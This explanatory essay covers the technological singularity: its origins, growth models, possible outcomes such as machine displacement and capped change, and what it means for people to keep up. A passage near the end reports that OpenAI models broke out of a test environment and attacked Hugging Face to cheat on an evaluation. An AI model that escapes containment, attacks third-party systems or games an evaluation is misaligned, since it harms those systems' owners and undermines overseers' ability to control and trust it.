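# Whether people living through a technological singularity could tell which outcome they were in

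## What a technological singularity is and how growth is described

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast or too deeply for people to follow or predict. Writers who use the term disagree about what would cause such a period and how it would unfold. Machines might take over the work that drives change, the change might run into a limit, or it might keep speeding up. Whether people living through it could tell which of these was happening depends partly on what "singularity" means. The word has had two quite different meanings almost from the start.

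### Where the idea came from

The earliest known use of the term is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician, who had died in February 1957. They had discussed how ever faster technical progress and changes in how people live gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam did not date the conversation, and the wording is his. The paper *singularity as phase transition* (2011) concedes that we can only guess which kind of singularity von Neumann had in mind, then proposes a curve like 1/x, which goes to infinity as x goes to zero. The guess is reasonable but doesn't quite fit the phrase, because in mathematics the singularity in 1/x is not an "essential" one. Close to an essential singularity, a function comes as near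 as you like to every value instead of heading steadily for infinity. Perhaps neither man meant the phrase technically.

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

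The explosion needs more than one round of redesign, with each better machine designing one that is better still. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left this repetition implicit. Good also doesn't specify how much each machine improves on the last or how long each redesign takes, and the shape of the growth depends on both. If every round took a year and added the same amount of ability, ability would rise in equal yearly steps, which is too steady to count as an explosion.

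Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". Vinge's web page, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The better-known statement came ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, forecast the creation of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and expected to be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our old models must be discarded". According to Vinge, science-fiction writers were the first to notice the problem. They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge considered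 superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that von Neumann had had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, later reduced the position to two claims, neither of which refers to infinity: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and the progress that follows it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than any before.

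The inventor Ray Kurzweil shifted the emphasis from superhuman minds to the pace of change. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes a future period in which technological change would be so rapid and deep that it would irreversibly transform human life. Kurzweil also quoted Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own words and interpreted "ever accelerating" as exponential, although an exponential curve has no singularity.

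### The infinite and the horizon

Much of the confusion comes from black holes. In theory, the singularity of a black hole lies at its centre, where density becomes infinite. The event horizon is a surface around the centre from inside which no light escapes, so outsiders cannot see in. A traveller who falls in crosses the horizon first and reaches the centre a finite time later. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the horizon as well as at the centre. Ord recounts that physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon came from the choice of coordinates, whereas no change of coordinates removes the one at the centre.

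Talk of a technological singularity combines the idea of a quantity that becomes infinite at some date with the idea of a horizon past which one cannot see. Either can occur without the other. The function 1/x becomes infinite at zero, but anybody can calculate it as close to zero as they like, so it has no horizon in this sense. And a future could be finite in every respect, even static, and still be beyond anything that people today could foresee.

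In the book's *Epilogue*, Kurzweil gives the mathematical meaning of a singularity, a value beyond any limit, and then denies that the Singularity reaches infinite levels of computation, memory or anything else measurable. He puts the universe's capacity to support intelligence at about 10^90 calculations per second, which is enormous but finite. He keeps the comparison from physics to an event horizon, which is difficult to see past, but adds that people can still reason about what lies beyond it, much as physicists reason about the inside of black holes.

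Others have made the same distinction. In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on a Princeton technology-policy blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten finds no theoretical basis for expecting machine intelligence to improve at a literally infinite rate. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, criticizes people who assume that the word must involve a mathematical infinity and so dismiss the subject as unphysical. Researchers whose equations do contain an infinity rarely believe in it, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. They typically expect the equation to stop matching reality some time before the date at which it reaches infinity, and they use it for the period it fits.

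Imprecise language about growth adds to the confusion. *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, an otherwise sensible complaint about the term, describes 1/x as increasing "exponentially towards infinity" near zero. The increase is hyperbolic, so it approaches infinity as x approaches zero, whereas an exponential function stays finite at every finite value of x.

### Level, speed and growth rate

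Let A stand for the level of whatever technology is improving: the speed of computers, say, or the stock of useful knowledge. The speed of change, dA/dt, is the amount that A gains per unit of time. The growth rate, g, is the speed divided by the level:

g = (dA/dt) / A

If a workshop with 100 machines adds 10 a year and a factory with 10,000 adds 1,000 a year, the factory adds machines 100 times as fast, but both have a growth rate of 0.1 a year.

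If the growth rate g holds steady, the level doubles every 0.693/g years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). In CITP's examples, a bank balance growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23.

A growth rate of 0.7 a year means that the level roughly doubles in a year, not that it rises by 70%, because gains compound within the year as well as between years. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles every eighteen months, the growth rate is about 0.46 a year and capacity rises by about 60% each year. When growth is only a few per cent a year, the growth rate and the yearly percentage rise are almost equal.

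### Four kinds of growth

Growth curves can be classified by how the growth rate changes as the level rises. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) covers the main cases. If the growth rate falls linearly as the level rises, growth is logistic. If the rate stays constant, growth is exponential. If it rises linearly, the level goes to infinity at a fixed time.

**Linear growth** adds the same amount every year:

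dA/dt = k, so A = A₀ + kt

Here A₀ is the starting level. The speed is constant, so the growth rate k/A falls as the level rises, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

**Exponential growth** adds the same proportion every year:

dA/dt = gA with g constant, so A = A₀e^(gt)

Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with a lake whose lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1% of the water when the owner goes on holiday. After seven doublings there are 128 times as many, and the owner returns to a covered lake and dead fish, although the growth rate never changed. Kurzweil also writes of the "knee" of an exponential curve, the place where it seems to turn upwards, but its position depends on the chart's scale. Extending the vertical axis to include larger numbers moves the knee to a later date.

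**Logistic growth** starts out almost exponential and then meets a ceiling, K:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While A is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and has little effect. As A rises, the bracket shrinks. The growth rate peaks when A reaches half of K and then falls, which produces an S-shaped curve. Sandberg suggests that technology might grow this way. If the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, and new ones get harder to find as the known ones accumulate, then knowledge could follow a logistic curve, with K as everything knowable.

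**Hyperbolic growth** has a growth rate that rises with the level:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with ε above zero

Dividing both sides by A gives g = cA^ε. The growth exponent ε therefore measures how strongly the level feeds back into the growth rate. At ε = 1, doubling the level doubles the growth rate. Setting ε to zero turns the same equation into exponential growth, and setting it to −1 gives linear growth. (Readers who go to the originals will find other letters: Ord's r and Sandberg's φ both stand for 1 + ε.)

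All four curves in the table start at level 1 with a growth rate of 0.1 a year, or slightly less for the logistic curve.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic, K = 100 | Hyperbolic, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | 2.67 | infinite |
| 20 | 3 | 7.39 | 6.95 | no value |
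| 50 | 6 | 148 | 60 | no value |
| 100 | 11 | 22,026 | 99.6 | no value |
| Long run | climbs for ever at one speed | passes every level eventually | levels off at 100 | ends at year 10 |

The hyperbolic curve takes nine years to grow tenfold and less than eleven months to grow tenfold again. The exponential and logistic curves are within 2% of each other at year 10, but by year 100 the exponential curve is more than two hundred times as high as the logistic one.

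### Vertical and horizontal asymptotes

An asymptote is a line that a curve approaches ever more closely. The hyperbolic curve in the table has a vertical asymptote at year 10. It passes 1,000 at year 9.99 and a million at year 9.99999, and it passes every finite level before year 10. After year 10, the formula gives negative numbers (minus 1 at year 20), which make no sense as levels of technology.

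The logistic curve has a horizontal asymptote at 100, which it approaches but never reaches. It gets to 99.9 around year 115 and 99.99 around year 138, and each additional 9 after the decimal point takes another 23 years.

On a graph of growth over time, a vertical asymptote marks a date and a horizontal asymptote marks a level. Exponential growth approaches neither, because it eventually passes every level and has a finite value at every date. Growth can even be faster than any exponential and still have no vertical asymptote.

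### The blow-up date

For hyperbolic growth, two numbers fix how far off the vertical asymptote is: the current growth rate g and the exponent ε. The shortest derivation goes through the growth time, 1/g, which is how long the quantity would take to add its own current size at its current speed. Since g = cA^ε, the growth time is A^(−ε)/c. Its rate of change follows from the chain rule:

d(1/g)/dt = −(ε/c) × A^(−ε−1) × dA/dt

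Putting in dA/dt = cA^(1+ε) cancels everything except −ε. The growth time therefore shrinks by ε years with every year that passes, at a perfectly steady pace. It stands at 1/g now, so it runs out after

time left = 1/(εg)

At that moment both the growth rate and the level are infinite. With the table's values, that moment comes after 1/(1 × 0.1) = 10 years, as expected. Solving the equation gives A = A₀(1 − εgt)^(−1/ε), where g is the initial growth rate, and the bracket reaches zero at the same time. *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models* (2016) gives the same result in different notation.

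When ε = 1, the growth time equals the time left until the singularity. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO$_2$ Emissions* (2025) applies this to human population. On its hyperbolic curve, the growth time was 300 years three centuries ago and 200 years two centuries ago. Under exponential growth, the growth time would stay constant.

Infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time if each takes half as long as the last. *Financial bubbles* (2014) illustrates this with a population that starts at 2% growth and whose growth rate doubles each time the population does. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second 17.3, the third 8.7, and the infinite series adds up to 69.3 years. The formula above gives 50 years for the same starting rate with ε = 1, because its growth rate rises continuously, while the stepwise version holds the rate fixed until each doubling is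 complete.

Weak feedback delays the singularity but does not prevent it. If the growth rate starts at 2% a year and is proportional to x^ε, the blow-up is 500 years away when ε is 0.1 and 5,000 years away when ε is 0.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through a series of such cases in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, after being surprised that an equation as simple as dx/dt = x² blows up at all. He found that as the exponent on x, 1 + ε, falls towards 1, the singularity moves further into the future but "never actually goes away". The curve becomes an ordinary exponential only when ε is exactly zero.

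The date of the singularity also depends on the level at which growth starts. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* uses the mathematicians' term for this, a "movable" singularity. If two societies followed the same equation with ε = 1 and one started at half the other's level, it would take twice as long to reach the singularity.

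## The outcomes: displacement, capped change and endless acceleration

A growth curve shows how fast technology improves, but not who is improving it or whether anyone can follow it. When people in the 1990s began to sort the ideas called "singularity", their lists mixed growth curves, changes in who was in charge, and limits on what anyone could foresee.

### Sandberg's three singularities

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited people to comment on Vinge's idea, and he put the results online as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One contributor, the Australian writer Damien Broderick, reported that Anders Sandberg had tried to separate the kinds of singularity that people had proposed.

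Sandberg had found three versions of the singularity. In a Transcension, people become more than human by augmenting their bodies and brains or uploading their minds to computers, and the result is unknowable to us. At the Inflexion Point, progress that has followed an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and begins to slow. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which people can't predict or understand much of what is going on, because it has become too strange.

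A Transcension and an Inflexion Point are possible events in the world, whereas the Wall is a limit on what an observer can see. A better-informed observer would meet it later or not at all. Broderick noticed that the Wall somewhat resembles the Transcension and called the resemblance "a side-effect of our ignorance". Whatever lies behind the Wall looks mysterious, whether or not it is anything like a realm of superhuman beings. Broderick made the remark in passing and only about the Transcension, but it also applies to the Inflexion Point, because someone who cannot see past the Wall cannot see a slowing curve behind it.

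Everyday usage ran these ideas together. Sandberg's own web page, Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, gives the usual meaning as a future time when change is too fast for us to imagine what will happen and when humanity becomes posthumanity. That is the Wall and the Transcension in one definition. The page also reports a quite different definition from the Extropians' list of frequently asked questions, the time when technological development is at its fastest. On a logistic curve, this is the midpoint, where the speed dA/dt peaks. (The growth rate has been falling all along.)

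### Components, causes and meanings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the thirteen, found three claims in the word "singularity", which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality is extremely fast technological change. Superintelligence is the creation of minds that surpass human ones. Unpredictability is the claim that it is impossible to know what comes afterwards. Bostrom asked whether Verticality and Superintelligence would count as a singularity if people could still predict a good deal. He called the question purely verbal, but thought people needed to settle it to avoid talking past one another.

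Bostrom also doubted that Unpredictability was true. He argued that a superintelligence would probably spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that economics would help to predict what several competing superintelligences would do. He also argued that if nobody could anticipate the effects of their actions, nobody would have a reason to steer events towards a good outcome. In his reply, Vinge treated Verticality as only a plausible side effect of superhuman intelligence.

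None of the three entries on Bostrom's list (verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability) is a complete outcome. Verticality describes a steep stretch of a growth curve but not what happens at the top. Superintelligence is a possible cause of that stretch. Unpredictability, like the Wall, is a limit on knowledge.

Sandberg later drew up a longer list of nine meanings, lettered A to I, with some of the people who used each.

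| Meaning | What it refers to | What kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth (Kurzweil) | Growth curve with its end left open |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Cause |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still (Good) | Cause |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates a mind beyond the human level | Cause |
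| E. Prediction horizon | People cannot foresee what comes next (Vinge) | Limit on knowledge |
| F. Phase transition | A shift to new forms of organization, such as machines succeeding humanity | Outcome; displacement in some versions |
| G. Complexity disaster | Rising interdependence ends in a crisis | Outcome outside the three |
| H. Inflexion point | Logistic growth passes its midpoint | Outcome; capped change |
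| I. Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast at a finite date | Outcome; asymptotic approach |

Sandberg saw three main groups in the nine: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. These are close to Bostrom's three. In the 1998 discussion, Vinge used a different division, between a hard (sudden) takeoff, a soft (gradual) one, and no singularity at all. Vinge added "or is not recognizable" in brackets to the last of these.

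The division into displacement, capped change and asymptotic approach is a composite that none of these writers uses. Displacement comes mainly from Vinge and from some versions of the phase transition, capped change from Sandberg's Inflexion Point and older arguments about the end of progress, and asymptotic approach from growth equations with ε above zero. Other outcomes are possible. A civilization could collapse, as in the complexity disaster, or destroy itself, which Vinge thought quite plausible.

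### Displacement

Displacement means that machines do the work and make the decisions that drive technological change, and that people no longer matter to its course. One test is whether technology would go on developing much as before if everyone stopped contributing. The definition doesn't depend on how fast technology changes.

The worry that machines could out-reason people is much older than the computer. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, traces it to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Butler had made a similar point in a New Zealand newspaper nine years earlier. Good's forecast had depended on the machine being docile. Vinge answered in *Technological Singularity* that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

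Michael Nielsen, a physicist who commented in Hanson's symposium, was less sure that intelligence leads to control. He defined a "Dominant AI" as one that takes over every area where people care about dominance. A highly intelligent machine might not want to do that, just as the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. It might also occupy a different niche. Humans and bacteria can both be said to dominate the Earth, depending on the measure, and neither has pushed the other out.

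This is a good objection to Dominant AI but a weaker one to displacement, which requires much less. Machines could leave people in charge of governments, courts and family life and still displace them from the development of technology. Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria and extended it, suggesting that people might not recognize a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature. In that case, displacement could happen without anyone noticing.

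Sandberg's Transcension only partly overlaps with displacement, because the minds in charge might once have been human. Vinge had also included human enhancement among the routes to superhuman intelligence. For people who did not take part, the distinction might matter little in practice, since decisions would pass to minds they could not understand. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected most of humanity to be in that position. He wrote that a small group might advance beyond view while the majority were barely aware of it.

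### Level caps and speed caps

In capped change, either the level of technology or the speed at which it changes reaches a limit. The two kinds of limit leave different evidence.

A level cap is a ceiling like the K of a logistic curve, so the speed of change eventually falls back towards zero. A speed cap lets the level rise for ever but stops change from getting any faster. Since "faster" can refer to speed or growth rate, a speed cap has two versions. A limit on the speed dA/dt leads to linear growth, and a limit on the growth rate g leads to exponential growth.

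| Outcome | Speed, dA/dt | Growth rate, g | Level, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level cap | Rises, peaks, falls towards zero | Falls towards zero | Approaches a ceiling |
| Speed cap on dA/dt | Rises, then stays constant | Falls towards zero | Climbs for ever by equal steps |
| Speed cap on g | Keeps rising | Rises, then stays constant | Doubles at equal intervals for ever |
| Asymptotic approach | Becomes infinite at a finite date | Becomes infinite at the same date | Becomes infinite at the same date |

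The difference matters to people who have fallen behind. The logistic curve from the earlier table, which has a ceiling of 100, rises fastest around year 46, at 2.5 units a year, and by year 100 its speed is below 0.05 units a year. An exponential curve with the same start but a speed cap of 2.5 units a year reaches the cap in year 32 and then climbs in a straight line, to about 195 by year 100.

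Change reaches the same top speed under the level cap and the speed cap. Suppose people can follow at most one unit of change a year. Under the level cap, change outpaces them from about year 25 to year 67 and then becomes slow enough to follow again, though they would have four decades of changes to catch up on. Under the speed cap, change outpaces them from year 23 and never slows down.

A speed cap can also be far higher than people could follow. Hanson fitted the history of the world economy with a series of exponential growth modes, which Sandberg describes as a limit on the growth rate within each mode. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The growth rate stayed roughly constant within each mode, and the comparatively quick transitions between them multiplied it by about 250 and then 140.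 Another jump of similar size would produce an economy that doubled every nine to sixteen days. Few people living in that economy would describe its growth rate as capped, even though it would be.

### Why change might meet a limit

Sandberg notes that if knowledge follows a logistic curve because there are only so many facts to find, the singularity would be the inflexion point of a transition, very brief by historical standards, from almost no technology to all possible technology. Knowledge would be bounded, but Sandberg allows that other kinds of value could keep growing. The usual argument that growth must end because resources run out is also weaker for knowledge and culture than for material goods, since it isn't obvious that ideas use up much of anything.

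In the early 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that scientific growth had to saturate, regardless of how much there was to know. The numbers of scientists and journals had grown exponentially for about three centuries. If they had kept doubling at the same pace, there would eventually have been more scientists than people, so growth had to slow. This is a strong argument, but it limits the number of scientists, not what they discover. If a fixed number of scientists made discoveries at a steady pace, knowledge would grow linearly, which amounts to a speed cap.

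The pace may not hold steady, though. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that the total number of first-rate scientific findings rises with the logarithm of the total investment in science. If total investment doubles every fifteen years, each fifteen-year period brings the same number of first-rate findings, so progress is linear even though investment grows exponentially. Once investment can no longer keep doubling, for Price's reason or any other, each new batch of findings takes longer than the last. Progress then keeps slowing but never reaches a ceiling, so it fits neither kind of cap. The number of second-rate findings, which may still be useful, could keep growing in proportion to investment.

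In the late 1960s, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that progress depended on a human drive to master the world. He thought the security progress brings would weaken that drive until people settled into a comfortable golden age. His argument would no longer hold after displacement, because progress would not depend on human motives. Vinge accepted a version of Stent's golden age for a world with advanced nanotechnology (the ability to build things molecule by molecule) but no superhuman intelligence. He thought tools and design problems in that world would become so complex that progress would level off.

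In the symposium Vinge proposed, half in jest, a formula for such a limit, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this formula, the maximum effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. If hardware kept doubling on schedule, software would then improve by equal steps, as in Rescher's law. Vinge didn't claim that this was true, but in September 1998 he ranked a failure to manage the complexity of software as the second most likely future, after a very hard takeoff. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if engineers went on designing large systems line by line, and on the singularity if they turned to less deterministic, more biological methods. The most capable software now consists of neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing out their rules, so by Vinge's test this particular limit looks less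 likely than it did then.

Hanson objected to runaway growth on the grounds that improvements get harder to find. An engineer who makes herself 1% smarter finishes the next redesign sooner only if the next 1% is no harder to find, and people tend to take the easiest improvements first. Hanson pointed out that computers had made engineers much more effective for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chips became harder to design as the engineers improved. In the growth equation, rising difficulty lowers ε. If it exactly cancels the feedback, ε is zero and growth is exponential. If it outweighs the feedback, the growth rate falls as the level rises.

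The philosopher Max More argued that even a superintelligence would be held back by its need for money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organizations, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Hanson added that people had always had more ideas than they could put to use, and that the rate at which society absorbed change had long been one of the constraints. These arguments for a cap on the speed of change weaken to the extent that machines replace the slow parts of the process. Vinge thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on humans.

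Benford offered the shortest argument of all: a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and there is always some resistance. By resistance Benford meant glitches, failures of power and the general tendency of things not to work perfectly. As mathematics, the claim needs a condition. Consider the hyperbolic curve from the earlier table, which becomes infinite in year 10. Subtract losses in proportion to the level, large enough to halve the initial growth rate:

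dA/dt = 0.1A² − 0.05A

The curve still becomes infinite, only now in about year 14, because the gains grow with the square of the level and soon dwarf the losses. To stop the explosion, the losses must grow faster than the gains do:

dA/dt = 0.1A² − 0.001A³

Here gains and losses balance at level 100. The curve rises steeply past 99 before year 11 but never reaches 100. So resistance turns an asymptotic approach into a level cap only if it increases quickly enough as technology advances.

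Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues found the same problem in a model of cities. In their equation, upkeep rises in proportion to a city's size. If wealth and innovation rise faster than size, upkeep does not prevent a finite-time singularity. They concluded that resources would run short first, and that the city would then collapse unless innovation reset the conditions for growth. Each reset would have to come sooner than the last, so avoiding collapse would require ever faster change.

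### Asymptotic approach

An asymptotic approach is growth that would become infinite at a finite time. It has the clearest mathematics of the three outcomes but, as Sandberg notes, few or no advocates. Vinge wrote in reply to Benford that "my version of a singularity does not imply that anything become 'infinite'". In another reply he conceded that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably its suggestion that something becomes infinite.

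Sandberg mentions only one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, in which a collapsing universe processes an infinite amount of information before it ends. The collapse takes a finite time by an ordinary clock, but the minds inside it think faster and faster and experience an endless future. The theory requires a collapsing universe, but in 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion of ours is speeding up.

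The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen required that a plausible history of knowledge never reach infinity at a finite date, nor vanish at a finite date in the past. If knowledge, A, grows as dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), an ε above zero breaks the first condition and an ε below zero breaks the second, so only exponential growth remains. Sandberg objects that a simplified model needn't hold for all time to be useful, and that Newton's theory of gravity also contains singularities. So someone can believe that growth is hyperbolic today and that it will eventually be capped.

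Change can accelerate endlessly without an asymptote. Ordinary exponential growth accelerates if one measures its speed, which rises forever, though its growth rate stays constant. In double exponential growth, the growth rate also rises without limit, but the level is finite at every date. Kurzweil proposed a model of this kind, in which existing knowledge speeds up the growth of knowledge while computing resources grow exponentially, independently of knowledge. Sandberg questions why those resources should not also grow with knowledge. If they did, the equations would again produce a finite-time singularity.

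The boundary between these cases is surprisingly fine. Moravec's equations, as Sandberg reports them, include one in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level and another in which it rises with the square of the logarithm. Let both start at level 1 with a growth rate of 0.1 a year:

dA/dt = 0.1(1 + ln A)A

dA/dt = 0.1(1 + (ln A)²)A

Growth with the plain logarithm is double exponential and never becomes infinite. Growth with the squared logarithm becomes infinite after 15.7 years. In year 10, however, the plain logarithm has taken technology to level 5.6 and the squared logarithm only to 4.7. The curve without an asymptote is ahead. The other overtakes it in year 11 or so, and when it becomes infinite the double exponential has reached only about 45.

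### How the outcomes combine

Displacement can occur with any growth curve, because it is about who drives change, while caps and asymptotes describe the curve's shape. It doesn't even require acceleration, since machines that improve at a steady pace will eventually overtake people who don't improve.

Bostrom described a scenario that amounts to displacement under a level cap. A superintelligence with fixed values would gradually rearrange all the matter within its reach to best serve those values. After that, it would have little reason to change anything. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because once history was on such a track, it would follow it to the end. If the machine had its builders' values, the builders might be very satisfied with the result, but they would no longer control what happened.

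Hanson's economic model, which Sandberg reviews, combines displacement with a finite growth rate. Computers at first complement human workers and raise the demand for skilled labour. Once machine intelligence is cheap enough to replace the workers, wages fall along with the price of computers. The economy's doubling time shrinks to months, and the change from human to machine dominance could take only a few years. Hanson did not assume that faster economic growth would also speed up technological progress, so the model has no feedback to push growth towards infinity.

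Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, published a model in 1985 that combines displacement with an asymptotic approach. In the model, a community of human computer scientists gets help from machines about as capable as they are. The larger the combined community, the faster computing power per dollar doubles, and the more machine scientists each dollar then buys. If the first year's spending buys machines equal to the whole human community, the total becomes infinite in under five years. With a tenth of the spending, reaching infinity takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21. The number of humans stays fixed, so their share of the work shrinks towards zero.

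An asymptote can also occur without displacement. In the economist Michael Kremer's model of long-run history, more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and population and technology both become infinite at a finite date. The model contains no thinking machines, so humans drive all the growth.

One quantity can level off while another keeps accelerating. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to Hanson's symposium, remarked that people pay most attention to whichever trend is about to peak. They had watched population, then energy use, then the expansion into space, and by 1998 they were watching computer memory and speed. François Meyer and Jacques Vallée argued in 1975 that technological growth in many fields had probably been hyperbolic overall, although each individual technology followed a logistic curve, which eventually levels off. They did not believe that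 the total could become infinite, and expected its growth to end in either "soft regulation" or a catastrophe.

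## What it means to keep up, and what it means to be inside

Displacement, capped change and asymptotic approach describe what happens to technology. Most definitions of the singularity also require that people can no longer keep up, and it isn't obvious when that has happened. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. The week before, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported both remarks and the objections of an analyst, Brian Jackson, that the models had been working on a task people had set them and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

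OpenAI's researchers had failed to predict what their models would do, but they could still stop them. The disagreement was almost entirely over which of those abilities counts as keeping up.

### Four ways of keeping up

Keeping pace with technology could mean at least four abilities: understanding new technology, predicting what comes next, adapting lives and institutions, and checking or directing the work. This division is an interpretation, because writers on the singularity rarely specify which ability they mean. Each ability has its own human-pace threshold, the rate of change above which people can no longer keep up in that sense.

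The general public often loses understanding long before it loses anything else. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams estimated that barely one or two hundred people in the world could follow the mathematics of the latest science. Everyone else could still ride an electric tram without understanding the mathematics.

Even the people who understand a technology best can fail to predict its progress. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, Kurzweil recalls the biochemists who doubted in 1990 that anyone could transcribe the human genome within fifteen years. They had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it, so a century seemed more realistic. The project took thirteen years. Garry Kasparov scorned chess computers in 1992 and lost to one five years later. Kurzweil picked experts who had guessed too low, but he also mentions the investors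 of the late 1990s, who expected far too much of the internet too soon. People can also sometimes predict the progress of a technology they don't understand. In 1985, anyone could have projected the internet's growth by assuming that its nodes would keep doubling every year, without knowing how a node worked.

People can understand a change and foresee its effects without being able to adapt to it. A handloom weaver in 1820 could understand how a power loom worked and foresee that it would lower his wages, but still have no other trade to go to.

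People can sometimes still check answers they no longer understand, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check. But there can be too many answers for one person to check. Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* cites a 1965 estimate that 15,000 academic journals were publishing perhaps a million significant papers a year. Someone who read ten papers a day would need about 274 years to read one year's output. Scientists kept up, more or less, by dividing the reading among themselves. So whether people can keep up also depends on whether we mean the average person, the best expert, or society as a whole.

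Directing the work can mean steering it or only stopping it, and stopping it takes less understanding. OpenAI could switch off models whose plans it hadn't foreseen, but that is weaker control than preventing the attack would have been. Losing the power to direct technology comes close to displacement, whereas people who only fail to understand or predict it are still in charge, if somewhat blindly.

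### Henry Adams and the year 1921

Adams thought that most people had already fallen behind. He measured progress by the world's coal output, which had doubled about every ten years since 1840, and found that steamship power fitted the same rule. In 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean on a ship with 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure for each earlier decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which was accurate enough for his purposes. Adams wrote that if science went on doubling its complexities every ten years, "even mathematics would soon succumb", as he believed the average mind had by 1850.

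In an essay dated 1 January 1909 and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams judged the average man of 1850 a little less harshly. He wrote that this man could understand Humphry Davy or Charles Darwin but not James Clerk Maxwell, the physicist who unified electricity and magnetism. Adams allowed that physicists might find the change easy, but said the new ideas were unintelligible to the "mere by-stander".

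Adams then worked out how much time was left. He assumed that each phase of human thought lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. The mechanical phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would therefore last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four more, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

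Better data could not fix this arithmetic, because the result of taking a square root depends on the unit. Measured in months, the mechanical phase lasted 3,600, so the next phase lasts 60 months, or five years. The ethereal phase then takes less than eight months, and thought reaches its limit in 1905, more than three years before Adams finished the essay. But he offered the scheme figuratively and left it to physicists to find the right formula.

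Adams had a date for the limit, but he didn't know what would happen there either. Thought might settle into an indefinitely long stationary period, which would be capped change, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as a worm turning into a butterfly.

Both of Adams's dates have now passed. By 1921 most physicists had given up the ether, and within a few years they had quantum mechanics, which is even harder for a layperson to follow. Most people have been unable to follow physics for well over a century and have carried on voting, trading and raising children, so what Adams took for the approach of a crisis turned out to be a normal condition.

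### *Future Shock* and false alarms

The journalist Alvin Toffler worried more about whether people could cope with change than whether they could understand it. In *Future Shock* (1970), he predicted that millions of psychologically normal people would find it "increasingly painful to keep up" in the three decades before the twenty-first century. Kirkus Reviews summed up future shock as the stress and disorientation that come from too much change in too short a time. This implies a limit to how much change people can adapt to, and Toffler did not think everybody would reach it at the same time. Some people thrived on change, while multitudes resisted it or fled.

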